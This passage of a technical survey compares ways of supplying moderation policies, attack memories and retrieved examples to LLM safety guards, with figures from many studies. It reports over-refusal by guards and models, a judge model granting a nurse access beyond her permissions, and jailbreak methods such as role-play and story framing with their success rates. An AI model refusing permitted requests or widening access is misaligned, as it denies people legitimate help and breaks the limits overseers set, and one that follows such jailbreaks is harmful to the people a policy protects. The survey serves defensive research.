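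Using examples also cost much more than using the whole policy, partly because many examples contained images. Checking all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $41 with the whole policy, $113 with prototypical examples and $494 with the nearest examples. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the costs were $63, $2,001 and $2,553. Gemma took about 6.5 times as long with prototypical examples as with the policy, and about 16 times as long with the nearest examples. A model can process a fixed policy or fixed examples once and reuse the work, but the nearest examples change with every post. Retrieving short text entries would cost less, but the model still couldn't reuse the work because the entries would also change.

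### Guard models with a new policy

On the random posts, both specialised guard models scored lower than the general-purpose models they were compared with. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 when given Bluesky's definitions and details, while Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it comes from, scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a guard model that Mistral trained to accept new policies, scored 0.13, against 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. It flagged 34% of the random posts, perhaps because the researchers ran it once for each of ten labels and flagged a post if any run did. Both guard models are much smaller than the general-purpose models, which may explain part of the gap.

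Training can make a small model easier to steer. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the same content under contradictory policies. A post might break a strict hate speech policy but comply with a narrow one, so the model had to read the policy to learn the right label. On policies and posts not used in training, its F1 was 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, but only 73% for harassment. Each check took less than 200 milliseconds. Each policy covered one kind of harm and was unusually precise, so the results don't show that CoPE could apply a platform's whole policy.

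### The rules that models cite

Majumdar and colleagues also asked models to quote the parts of the policy behind their verdicts on the moderated posts. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. These figures are weak evidence for retrieving only a few clauses, because the models gave their citations after reaching a verdict, and the uncited rules may still have influenced it. The posts also covered only nine labels, so the models had little reason to cite rules on topics such as fraud or copyright. An operator who deleted those rules would have none to apply to a fraudulent post.

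A greater risk is that a search returns only one of two conflicting rules, which might settle the verdict before the judge begins. Gemma and Qwen cited similar rules when they reached the same verdict, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts, but the correlation fell to 0.58 when they disagreed. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball. Gemma called it a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen called it safe and cited the allowance for provocative political commentary. A judge that reads both clauses can at least weigh them, although two of the researchers often disagreed about which model had decided such cases better.

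### Reading is cheap, reasoning is slow

Retrieving fewer clauses saves less time than the reduction in text suggests. Gemma checked about 61 posts a minute with only the definitions in the prompt and 49 with the whole policy, so it was only a fifth slower with twelve times as much policy text.

Models take far longer when they write out their reasoning. In *LPG*, Li and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, took 0.24 seconds per item when it answered directly and 8.4 seconds when it reasoned first. One processor handling the clinic's 10,000 requests in turn would need 40 minutes without reasoning and 23 hours with it. Reasoning raised average F1 from 49 to 65. When the researchers shuffled the rules, 89% of verdicts stayed the same with reasoning, compared with 80% without it.

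Their own system, Latent Policy Guardrail, keeps some of the reasoning without writing it out. It performs ten internal steps, four on the user's intent and six on the relevant rules, passing a list of numbers from each step to the next. It then outputs a verdict and the number of any rule broken. It took 0.75 seconds on average and reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Most of that lead came from a dataset with one relevant rule per item. On the harder dataset, with about 14 rules per item, Latent Policy Guardrail beat the guard model DynaGuard-8B by only 72.2% to 71.8%. Li and colleagues didn't test it on anything as long as Bluesky's 177 rules.

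In the shuffling test, DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy when the order of the rules changed. This also matters for retrieval, because a search that ranks clauses by similarity changes their order from one request to the next. With the whole policy in the prompt, the order stays the same and the operator can test it in advance.

### Choosing between them

None of these studies tested the same judge both with the whole of a long policy and with only the clauses a search retrieved from it, so the case for retrieving rules rests mainly on argument.

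| Option | Better choice when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in the prompt | The policy is about as long as Bluesky's and the judge is a capable general-purpose model | Evidence from ModerationBench |
| One rule at a time, with its exceptions | The judge is a smaller guard model and the rules depend on one another | Evidence from *SafePyramid*, at the cost of many checks |
| Retrieved clauses | The policy is far longer than the judge can apply reliably, and few rules concern any one request | Argument |
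| Fixed, typical examples | The boundary is easier to show than to describe | Argument; the evidence shows similar accuracy at a higher cost |
| Retrieved examples | The judge has training in using them, or past cases decide by vote | Mixed evidence from Class-RAG and CaseLaw |
| Trained classifier | The policy is stable and the operator has tens of thousands of labelled examples | OpenAI's experience, without published figures |

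The clinic's ten pages come to about 5,000 words, somewhat more than Bluesky's policy, so the clinic should first try putting the whole text in the prompt and add retrieval only if tests on its own requests show a benefit. A company serving hundreds of clinics could keep a separate policy for each and fetch the right one by the clinic's name. This lookup doesn't depend on similarity, and it keeps every rule together with its exceptions.

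## Keeping a memory of past attacks

A policy can't list every way people will try to get what it forbids, so some systems keep a store of past attacks, which records how people asked as well as what they wanted. Suppose the clinic's assistant refuses to diagnose a patient, who then asks again by giving the same symptoms to a character in a story. The rule against diagnosis still applies, but the new request may look more like a question about fiction than like anything in the policy. A record of an earlier attempt of the same kind would be a much closer match.

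### Showing the model safe answers to similar attacks

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a store of harmful requests, each paired with a safe response. Their system adds the entries closest to a new request, usually four, to the prompt as examples. The answering model then decides whether to refuse, without a separate judge.

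The store starts with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests and their refusals. When someone reports a new attack, the operator adds examples of it with safe responses, which another model can write. The researchers simulated this by adding 100 examples of each of three attacks. The table gives average attack success rates for three open models of seven to eight billion parameters.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
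|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, nearly all the entries the search retrieved were of the right type once the store held just 8 to 16 examples of that attack, even among 50,000 others. The search was less accurate for the translation attack, partly because the store already contained prompts in several languages.

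The model also needed few examples in its prompt. Across Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, two examples cut the average attack success rate from 55.9% to 18.5%, and four cut it to 16.2%. The paper reports an average below 10% with four examples, but its tables give about 10% even when the easier translation attack is included.

Finding the right examples doesn't guarantee a refusal. Skeleton Key still succeeded 32.6% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 42.9% without a defence. Since the search almost always found the right type of attack, most of these failures probably came from the model.

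Chen and colleagues found little change in the models' average scores on programming, mathematics and general knowledge. But they don't report a false refusal rate, and these test questions rarely resemble attacks. The clinic therefore can't tell from these results whether its assistant would start refusing patients who really are writing a story.

### Why a memory of attacks can block harmless requests

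A novelist might ask the clinic's assistant how a doctor in her story would explain the effect of sleep on blood pressure. The policy permits an answer, but if the store contains only attacks, the closest entry may be the one in which the patient used a story to seek a diagnosis. The judge would then have a closely matching attack to compare with the request, but no example of a similar request that it should allow.

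Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, call a memory of past attacks one-sided. In one of their tests, giving structured descriptions of attacks to a judge that had no memory greatly reduced successful attacks on a chat model but tripled false refusals. Their system, Membrane, stores the conditions for blocking a request together with the conditions for allowing a similar one.

Membrane made one of its entries from an attempt to obtain a long passage of *A Game of Thrones* through role-play and a harmless counterpart, which asked for an analysis of the political intrigue in a key scene. The entry reads roughly as follows.

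| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Attack strategy | Role-play |
| Requested action | Write text with a particular style and theme |
| Harm | Reproduces protected material |
| Block if | The request assigns a persona with special authority and calls for close knowledge of a protected work |
| Allow if | The request asks for analysis or criticism without reproducing the work |

Membrane files entries under eight named attack strategies, with a ninth category for anything else. An entry about role-play can therefore help with a role-play attack on a different subject. For agents, an entry also describes the type of action and a condition under which that action is safe.

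The wording of an entry still matters. This one also permits descriptions of fictional elements, but only "without generating new text", so it doesn't cover a fan's request for an original story in the author's style, which many platforms would allow.

### How Membrane updates and searches its memory

Each update starts with a harmful request and a harmless counterpart. The judge classifies both, and Membrane records whether it was right, let the harmful request through or refused the harmless one. Three components then handle the update:

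- **The planner**, a language model, compares the incident with the closest existing entries. It creates an entry, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing.
- **The writer**, also a language model, drafts the new or revised entry from the two requests.
- **The validator**, which is ordinary code, rejects entries with missing fields, near-duplicates and additions beyond a limit of 200 entries.

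The planner's choice depends mainly on whether the memory already covers the attack. For example, the judge correctly blocked the request for the novel, but the planner still created an entry because no existing one described that approach. The validator can check an entry's form but not whether its content is true, which is one reason Choi and colleagues tested poisoning separately.

Membrane first retrieves the 15 entries with the highest cosine similarity to the request, and a language model then marks each one as "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". The model looks for a shared strategy or purpose, since shared names and keywords can be accidental. The judge normally receives only the entries marked "applies" or "maybe". If there are none, Membrane still passes on the two closest entries.

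### Results on a chat model

Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the protected model and for every language model component of Membrane. They built the memory from 80 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, and 80 harmless counterparts. They froze the memory and tested it on 320 other requests of each kind, disguising the harmful ones with six published attacks. They had used the same attacks, but not the test requests, to build the memory. A separate experiment covered attacks they had not used to build it.

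The F1 score in this study differs from the usual combination of precision and recall. With *ASR* for the attack success rate and *FRR* for the false refusal rate, it is

F1 = 2(1 − *ASR*)(1 − *FRR*) / ((1 − *ASR*) + (1 − *FRR*))

This is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless requests allowed, so a judge that refuses everything scores zero. The score doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are.

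| Attack | Membrane: attack success | Membrane: false refusals | Membrane: F1 | Best other system: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16.0% | 4.1% | 89.5 | 85.3 (GuardReasoner) |
| PAP | 22.3% | 6.1% | 85.0 | 79.3 (GuardReasoner) |
| TAP | 8.2% | 4.9% | 93.4 | 81.3 (RAD) |
| ReNeLLM | 0.3% | 4.1% | 97.8 | 92.6 (RAD) |
| FlipAttack | 0.0% | 3.8% | 98.1 | 92.7 (GuardReasoner) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 20.5% | 2.9% | 87.4 | 86.5 (GuardReasoner) |

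Membrane had the highest F1 on each of the six attacks, although it beat GuardReasoner, a trained guard model, by less than one point on AutoDAN-Turbo. At its average error rates, Membrane would catch about 240 of the clinic's 270 harmful requests and refuse about 420 harmless ones, so only 36% of its refusals would be correct.

The results for RAD complicate the argument against one-sided memories. Choi and colleagues class RAD as one-sided, yet it refused only 2.8% to 4.4% of harmless requests, fewer than Membrane in five of the six tests. Its weakness was that it let attacks through, including 60.6% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo.

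The harmless requests may have been too easy to reveal the problem. A language model wrote them, and three of the researchers rated a sample of 100 for how harmful they looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.23, so most looked quite ordinary. Two outside collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous are a better test:

| Judge | XSTest: false refusals | OR-Bench-Hard: false refusals | XSTest: harmful requests blocked |
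|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without memory | 16.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
| Membrane | 9.1% | 33.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 18.7% | 82.0% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 73.9% | 91.0% |

The memory cut false refusals by over 40% on both collections while blocking at least as many harmful requests. This is the best evidence that paired entries help with lookalikes, since the judge was otherwise the same. But Membrane still refused a third of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, nearly twice as many as Llama Guard 3.

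### GuardAgent and AGrail

Choi and colleagues compared Membrane on agent tasks with two earlier systems that also have a memory. One of them, *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), checks an agent's actions against rules supplied by the operator. A language model turns the rules and the agent's log into a plan and then into program code, which the system runs to reach a verdict. The memory holds logs, plans and code from earlier tasks, so it records how to check a rule rather than how people attack.

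Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 316 requests for hospital data from physicians, nurses and administrators. Using GPT-4, GuardAgent classified 98.7% of the requests correctly and refused no permitted request. GPT-4 without the code step classified 97.5% correctly, but it identified all the forbidden data in only 67.9% of violations, compared with 97.5% for GuardAgent. Code helped because it applied the access list literally. In one case, a language model used as the judge added the diagnosis database to a nurse's permissions because answering the question required it.

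On 200 web tasks with six rules, GuardAgent was 90.0% accurate with GPT-4 and missed a fifth of the violations. Its precision with Llama-3.1-70B implies that it blocked 14 of the 100 permitted web tasks, although the paper reports that it never interfered with a permitted task with any model. The experiments provide little evidence about retrieval, because the memory started with only as many handwritten examples as the system retrieved.

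*AGrail* (2025) describes a guard that keeps learning while in use. It uses existing language models to detect risks in an agent's actions and find suitable safety policies, and it stores lessons in memory for later checks. It relies mainly on reasoning and calls outside tools only when necessary. The paper reports that fewer attacks succeeded than with other defences and that the agents remained effective.

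### Results on agent tasks

AgentHarm pairs each harmful task for tool-using agents with a harmless counterpart. Choi and colleagues built Membrane's memory from 32 pairs and tested it on 176 others. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the false refusal rate.

| Attack | Membrane | GuardAgent | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.3% / 7.4% | 10.8% / 52.3% | 50.0% / 31.3% |
| PAP | 53.2% / 14.0% | 35.8% / 52.3% | 55.7% / 29.0% |
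| TAP | 26.3% / 8.9% | 8.5% / 52.3% | 39.8% / 27.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 11.9% / 9.7% | 31.3% / 52.8% | 34.1% / 31.8% |
| FlipAttack | 0.9% / 12.3% | 19.3% / 53.4% | 26.7% / 32.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 42.8% / 8.0% | 24.4% / 52.8% | 47.2% / 30.7% |

Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 52% to 53% for GuardAgent and 27% to 32% for AGrail. It again had the highest F1 against every attack. But GuardAgent let fewer harmful tasks through in four of the six tests, and Membrane let through 53.2% of harmful tasks under PAP, an attack based on persuasion. An operator that can't accept refusing half of all harmless tasks would still prefer Membrane, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

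The model did not necessarily carry out a task that got through. The test had it describe the harmful actions and graded the result out of 100. Under PAP, the average grade across all harmful tasks fell from 31.4 without a guard to 19.5 with Membrane, a smaller drop than under most of the other attacks.

GuardAgent's false refusals are weak evidence against one-sided memories, because its memory doesn't consist of attacks. Xiang and colleagues also designed GuardAgent to enforce specific rules, whereas AgentHarm requires a general judgement of harmful intent.

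Membrane's low false refusal rate also depended on the model. When the researchers repeated the agent tests with the larger Qwen3-32B, it refused 35% to 48% of harmless tasks. With three other open models, the rate ranged from 11% to 42%. Without Membrane, these models refused at most 6%, so almost all of the false refusals came from the guard. The clinic couldn't assume the published 7% to 14% would hold for its model.

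### What the paired entries contribute

Choi and colleagues also added Membrane's components one at a time. The figures are averages over the six attacks and the undisguised requests, and come from a later version of the system.

| What the judge receives | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusals | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
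| Past requests with their verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Structured entries about attacks only | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Entries with conditions for allowing | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| The same, written from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, with the relevance check | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

Structured entries stopped far more attacks than raw past requests, but they also matched far more harmless requests. Adding a field for the conditions under which a request should be allowed barely helped until the writer also received a real harmless counterpart to the attack. False refusals then fell by more than half on agent tasks and by more than two thirds on HarmBench, while attack success hardly changed. An operator who copies this design therefore needs to collect harmless requests as carefully as attacks.

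A memory of only seven pairs produced about 20 points of the eventual 32.6-point gain in F1 on HarmBench. The benefit was less consistent when the memory had to transfer between attacks. When it contained examples of only one type of attack, the judge's average F1 against the other types was 80.8 on HarmBench and 69.5 on AgentHarm. Choi and colleagues describe this as keeping 87% to 88% of the performance on familiar attacks. But without a memory, the judge scored 60.5 on HarmBench and 71.5 on AgentHarm in the component tests, which also included undisguised requests. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that transfer helped on HarmBench and may have added nothing on AgentHarm.

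Membrane took an average of 12.9 seconds to check a HarmBench request, while RAD took 6.3. For an agent task, Membrane took 14.6 seconds, GuardAgent 5.9 and AGrail 25.2. Most of Membrane's delay came from the relevance check. Without that step, Membrane took about 2.4 seconds, but F1 fell from 93.4 to 91.7 on HarmBench and from 82.2 to 78.6 on AgentHarm. A clinic with patients waiting for replies might reasonably leave out the relevance check.

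### SafeHarbor: building both sides in advance

Membrane learns from incidents, whereas *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory of prohibitions and exemptions before deployment. It starts with a dataset of 4,956 harmful and 13,793 harmless examples and uses a language model to create harder versions of the attacks. For each attack, the system finds the three most similar harmless examples, and a language model writes a prohibition with a matching exemption.

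In one example, a user asks an agent to check a server's configuration and back up a folder of documents. The search returns a ban on copying private files without consent and an exemption for backing up work documents, and the judge allows the task. But the judge's fixed instructions already describe the user as an authorised administrator and tell it to favour helpfulness in ambiguous cases. These instructions largely settle the question of consent, so the example doesn't show what effect the exemption had by itself.

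A test on AgentHarm gives better evidence. With Qwen2.5-7B, SafeHarbor refused 89.2% of harmful tasks and 9.1% of harmless ones. Without the exemptions, it refused 94.3% of harmful tasks and 25.0% of harmless ones. The exemptions let a few more attacks through but prevented many false refusals. They didn't guarantee a low rate of false refusals, though. With GPT-4o, SafeHarbor refused 93.2% of harmful tasks and 25.0% of harmless ones, while A-Mem, a general-purpose memory system, refused 86.9% and 9.1%.

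Liu and colleagues also found that a larger memory could make the system worse. In a simplified version, increasing the number of stored attacks from 250 to 1,000 reduced false refusals from 19.3% to 8.0%. Increasing it further to 2,000 raised false refusals to 14.2%, while refusals of harmful tasks rose by only 0.6 points.

The way SafeHarbor merges entries may be partly responsible. It groups similar attacks and measures each group's entropy:

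*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is a weight based on how close attack *i* is to the centre of the group, and the weights add up to 1. A new attack in an existing group gets its own pair of rules only if it raises *H* by more than 0.7. If all members are about equally close to the centre, *H* is roughly log₂ *n* for *n* attacks. A second attack then raises *H* by 1, but a third raises it by only 0.58, and later ones by less. Most later attacks, even unusual ones, would therefore be merged into existing rules. The merging instructions favour the more general prohibition, so a rule can become broader as the memory grows.

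### RAG-Pref: retrieving good and bad responses

RAG-Pref stores examples of what an agent should and shouldn't do. Halloran (2026) developed it in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. RAG-Pref targets harmful requests that sound friendly and contain no suspicious words.

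One store holds preferred responses, such as refusals of attacks and correct actions for harmless tasks, and the other holds dispreferred responses, such as actions that carry out an attack. The system retrieves the closest examples from each store and instructs the model to follow the preferred ones and avoid the dispreferred ones. As in Safety Context Retrieval, the answering model decides.

Halloran compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the same preferred and dispreferred responses. The table shows the share of 115 test attacks that each model refused, averaged over ten attempts.

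| Model | Original | DPO | RAG-Pref | DPO and RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% | 63% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% | 28% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 64% | 68% |

Retrieval beat training in four of the five models. Preparing the stores took about six seconds, while training the largest model took 13.3 hours. Ordinary RAG, which lacks the dispreferred examples, made two of the models refuse fewer attacks than before.

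Halloran also offers a mathematical argument for the second store. Let *X* be the request, *Y* the response, and *W* and *L* the preferred and dispreferred examples. The information that the examples give about the response is

*I*(*Y*; *W*, *L* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *W* | *X*) + *I*(*Y*; *L* | *X*, *W*)

The last term can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the dispreferred examples affect the response. This proves that these examples can change the response, but not that they improve it. On two tests of general conversation, they accounted for less than 0.7% of the measured effect of retrieval.

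More seriously, the refusal test contains no harmless tool requests, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. An earlier paper on the method, *MCP Safety Training* (2025), discusses measures of both refusal and acceptance, but the 2026 results cover only refusals of attacks. They show that RAG-Pref makes models refuse more, but not whether the second store helps them tell an attack from an ordinary task.

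## When the lookup returns the wrong material

Most of the systems described so far search by similarity. Policies classify requests by criteria other than similarity, so the closest entry may have little to do with the rule that applies.

### Close in subject, opposite under the policy

The clinic's central rule depends on whether a patient is asking for general information or for the cause of someone's symptoms. In the table, the two requests about sleep differ by a few words, while the other two have almost nothing in common. The similarities in the table are invented.

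| Requests | Similarity | Verdicts under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Can poor sleep raise blood pressure?" and "Is poor sleep raising my blood pressure?" | 0.93 | allow, refuse |
| "My knee clicks on the stairs. What's wrong with it?" and "What are these red spots on my son's back?" | 0.35 | refuse, refuse |

Suppose the store contains only the general question about sleep and the question about the knee. When a patient asks whether poor sleep is raising her own blood pressure, the search returns the sleep entry, which permits an answer. When a parent asks about red spots, the knee entry is the useful precedent, but it scores only 0.35. Any minimum similarity low enough to keep the knee entry for the parent would also keep the sleep entry for the patient.

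Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that one list of numbers per text can't support every possible search result. Take a store of *n* entries, and require that for each set of *k* entries some request retrieves exactly that set, with a gap of at least 2*γ* between the lowest score inside the set and the highest outside it. Each embedding must then contain at least *d* numbers, where

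*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*)

and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. The proof shows that the requests for different sets must lie at least 2*γ* apart, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only so many such points.

For CaseLaw's 40,000 cases, with 16 retrieved at a time and a *γ* of 0.1, an embedding needs at least 58 numbers. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096, so this limit doesn't explain wrong matches in a safety store. But trained embedding models fall well short of what their size allows. Weller and colleagues built a test from statements as simple as who likes apples, and leading models failed it.

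### Raw text, summary or structured evidence

An operator can improve the match by changing the text before embedding it. Lu and colleagues compared three versions of the same 2,000 posts, half of them safe: the raw text, a summary by a language model, and the fields that NoteCap extracts. They repeated the test on CoPro prompts and used the same embedding model throughout. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

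| Text embedded | Safe posts | Unsafe posts | Safe CoPro prompts | Unsafe CoPro prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 66.0% / 68.8% | 67.4% / 64.6% | 61.0% / 66.9% | 71.3% / 65.8% |
| Summary | 73.0% / 74.5% | 74.0% / 72.5% | 68.2% / 73.3% | 77.3% / 72.6% |
| NoteCap's fields | 85.6% / 88.0% | 87.7% / 85.2% | 85.4% / 88.4% | 90.5% / 87.9% |

On the posts, raw text scored only moderately above the 50% expected by chance, and NoteCap's fields added about 20 points. The CoPro result fits the sleep example, because the raw embeddings of CoPro's paired prompts probably lie close together.

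In one published example, a woman describes how her partner slapped her, then asks whether all men are like that. A condensed version includes the slap and her warning to others but drops the question, while NoteCap's version keeps it. The question could decide the verdict, because one of the platform's exemptions covers factual accounts of an individual only if they don't generalise to a whole gender.

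NoteCap had been trained for this task, so its advantage could have come from the training or from the fields. A further test on 5,000 posts suggests that most of it came from the fields. Three general-purpose models filled in the same fields, and their recall was only 2 to 6 points below NoteCap's, compared with about 13 points below for the summaries. The clinic could therefore try a general model with a fixed template before training its own extractor. A useful field would record whether the patient is asking about a particular person's symptoms. The questions about the knee and the red spots would then match on that field, and the two questions about sleep would differ.

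### The same post with different neighbours

A general model may fill in the fields differently each time it reads the same post, which changes the embedding and the cases retrieved. Lu and colleagues ran each extractor five times on every post and counted the posts whose five nearest cases changed in any run, ignoring their order.

| Extractor | Safe posts affected | Unsafe posts affected |
|---|---|---|
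| Qwen-3.8-Max | 22.6% | 17.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| NoteCap | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These changes had little effect on average accuracy. Even for Qwen-3.8-Max, recall on safe posts had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points across the five runs. One replaced case will rarely overturn a vote of 16, and some changed verdicts may cancel out in the average. The changes can still affect individual users, because a platform that repeats the extraction during an appeal may find different precedents from those it first used. Saving the extracted fields with each verdict would avoid this.

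Stability doesn't make a match correct. Embedding the raw text also gave stable results, and they were the least accurate.

### When ordinary documents change a guard's verdict

If a language model reads the retrieved text, an irrelevant entry can also affect how it judges the request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving five guards 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were gpt-oss models with the same kind of instructions. The passages don't make a harmful request any safer, so the verdict should stay the same.

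The retrieved passages changed the guards' verdicts on 10.9% of requests on average, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. About 72% of the changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The share of harmful requests that the guards missed rose by 7.3 percentage points, which would mean about 20 more misses among the clinic's 270 harmful requests. When the guards checked responses instead, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. Of the 150 changes examined in that group, 64% were for the worse.

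The researchers also tested the guards on 1,569 harmless requests, most of which sound dangerous. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on these, but two thirds of those changes corrected a false refusal. In both tests, encyclopedic text made the guards more likely to answer "safe". The researchers then varied the conditions and tried two remedies.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number of passages | One was enough to change many verdicts, and more added little for most guards |
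| Random passages instead of relevant ones | Fewer changed verdicts for four of five guards on responses; mixed results on requests |
| Embedding search instead of keyword search | Fewer changes for most guards, but many remained |
| Different models writing the responses | Large differences with no consistent pattern |
| More reasoning, tested on gpt-oss-120b | About 0.5 points fewer changes on requests and 1.5 on responses |
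| An instruction to ignore the passages | Fewer changes for three of five guards on requests and for all five on responses |

With the instruction, however, four of the five guards were more likely to be wrong when they changed a verdict on a request. The instruction is also unsuitable for a guard that needs the retrieved text to reach its verdict. Such a guard should change its verdict when the lookup returns the right entry and keep it when the lookup returns the wrong one, so an operator has to check whether the changes were correct as well as count them.

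Guard models can be unstable even without retrieval. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of six guard models, found that rewording a text without changing its meaning altered the verdict for 36% to 75% of texts that a guard had confidently called unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had confidently called safe.

### Irrelevant safety advice

Wikipedia passages are a poor substitute for entries in a safety store. Sun and Zhang (2026) ran a closer test in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, with over 105,000 short notes from a working moderation system. A typical note describes when it applies, a common mistake and the right decision. The judge, Qwen3-8B, had to choose the exact category for 934 harmful and 566 harmless items.

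| Notes in the prompt | Exact category correct | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 95.7% | 6.4% |
| Random notes | 57.0% | 90.9% | 4.4% |
| One fixed summary | 69.4% | 94.7% | 5.2% |
| Ten retrieved notes | 82.1% | 98.8% | 7.1% |

Random notes helped the judge choose categories, perhaps because they showed how the company applies the categories. But they more than doubled the share of harmful items it missed, from 4.3% to 9.1%. As with the Wikipedia passages, irrelevant text made the judge more lenient. Retrieved notes cut the share missed to 1.2% but slightly increased false refusals. At these rates, the clinic would miss about 25 of its 270 harmful requests with random notes, 12 with no notes and 3 with retrieved notes.

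Accuracy rose from 65.8% with one retrieved note to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with 30, probably because the additional notes were less relevant.

Newer models also benefited from retrieval. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 90.4% accuracy with it, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash reached about 86%. Random notes changed these models' accuracy by only 0.8 to 3.2 points. Sun and Zhang report only category accuracy for them, so the results don't show whether random notes still make newer models miss more harm.

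The clinic can run the same test by replacing its retrieved entries with random ones. If the judge then misses more harmful requests than it does with no entries, a bad search will do more damage than no search.

### Harmless documents and harmful answers

Most research on the side effects of retrieval concerns documents that a model uses to answer a question, not to judge it. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), for example, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia passages. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with the passages. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for five of the 11.

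| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe passages made the problem worse, but 94.7% of the searches returned none. In some cases, the models used harmless information for harmful purposes, such as drawing on a page about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, they added their own knowledge despite instructions in the prompt to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising documents. Gemma-7B's low figures are misleading because it was poor at using the passages and refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in them.

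Two studies from 2026 refine this finding. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves to separate the effect of the documents' content from the quality of the search. All five open models gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer. Documents on the same topic but without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful responses only for Qwen-2.5-7B, and random documents led to the safest responses. Some of that safety came from models refusing because they couldn't find the information, not because the request was harmful. The three guard models that scored the responses agreed only moderately, so small differences between conditions mean little.

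Web pages that warn against a harmful act can also make a model more likely to help with it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) scored the responses of eight open models from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with a page opposing the act. The increase disappeared with off-topic pages, and hiding the subject's key terms restored refusals. The page probably makes the subject more prominent, and the model supplies the harmful details itself. Among six closed models, the increase was below 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

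### Harmful documents and needless refusals

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse a harmless question. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) again studied documents retrieved to answer questions. They mixed harmful and harmless passages in groups of three, five or seven. In one example, a question about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain comes with two useful passages and one about a fake medical certificate.

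Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals increased with the number of harmful passages and were most common for chemistry, followed by medicine and law. The clinic's ordinary questions are about medicine, one of the most affected fields.

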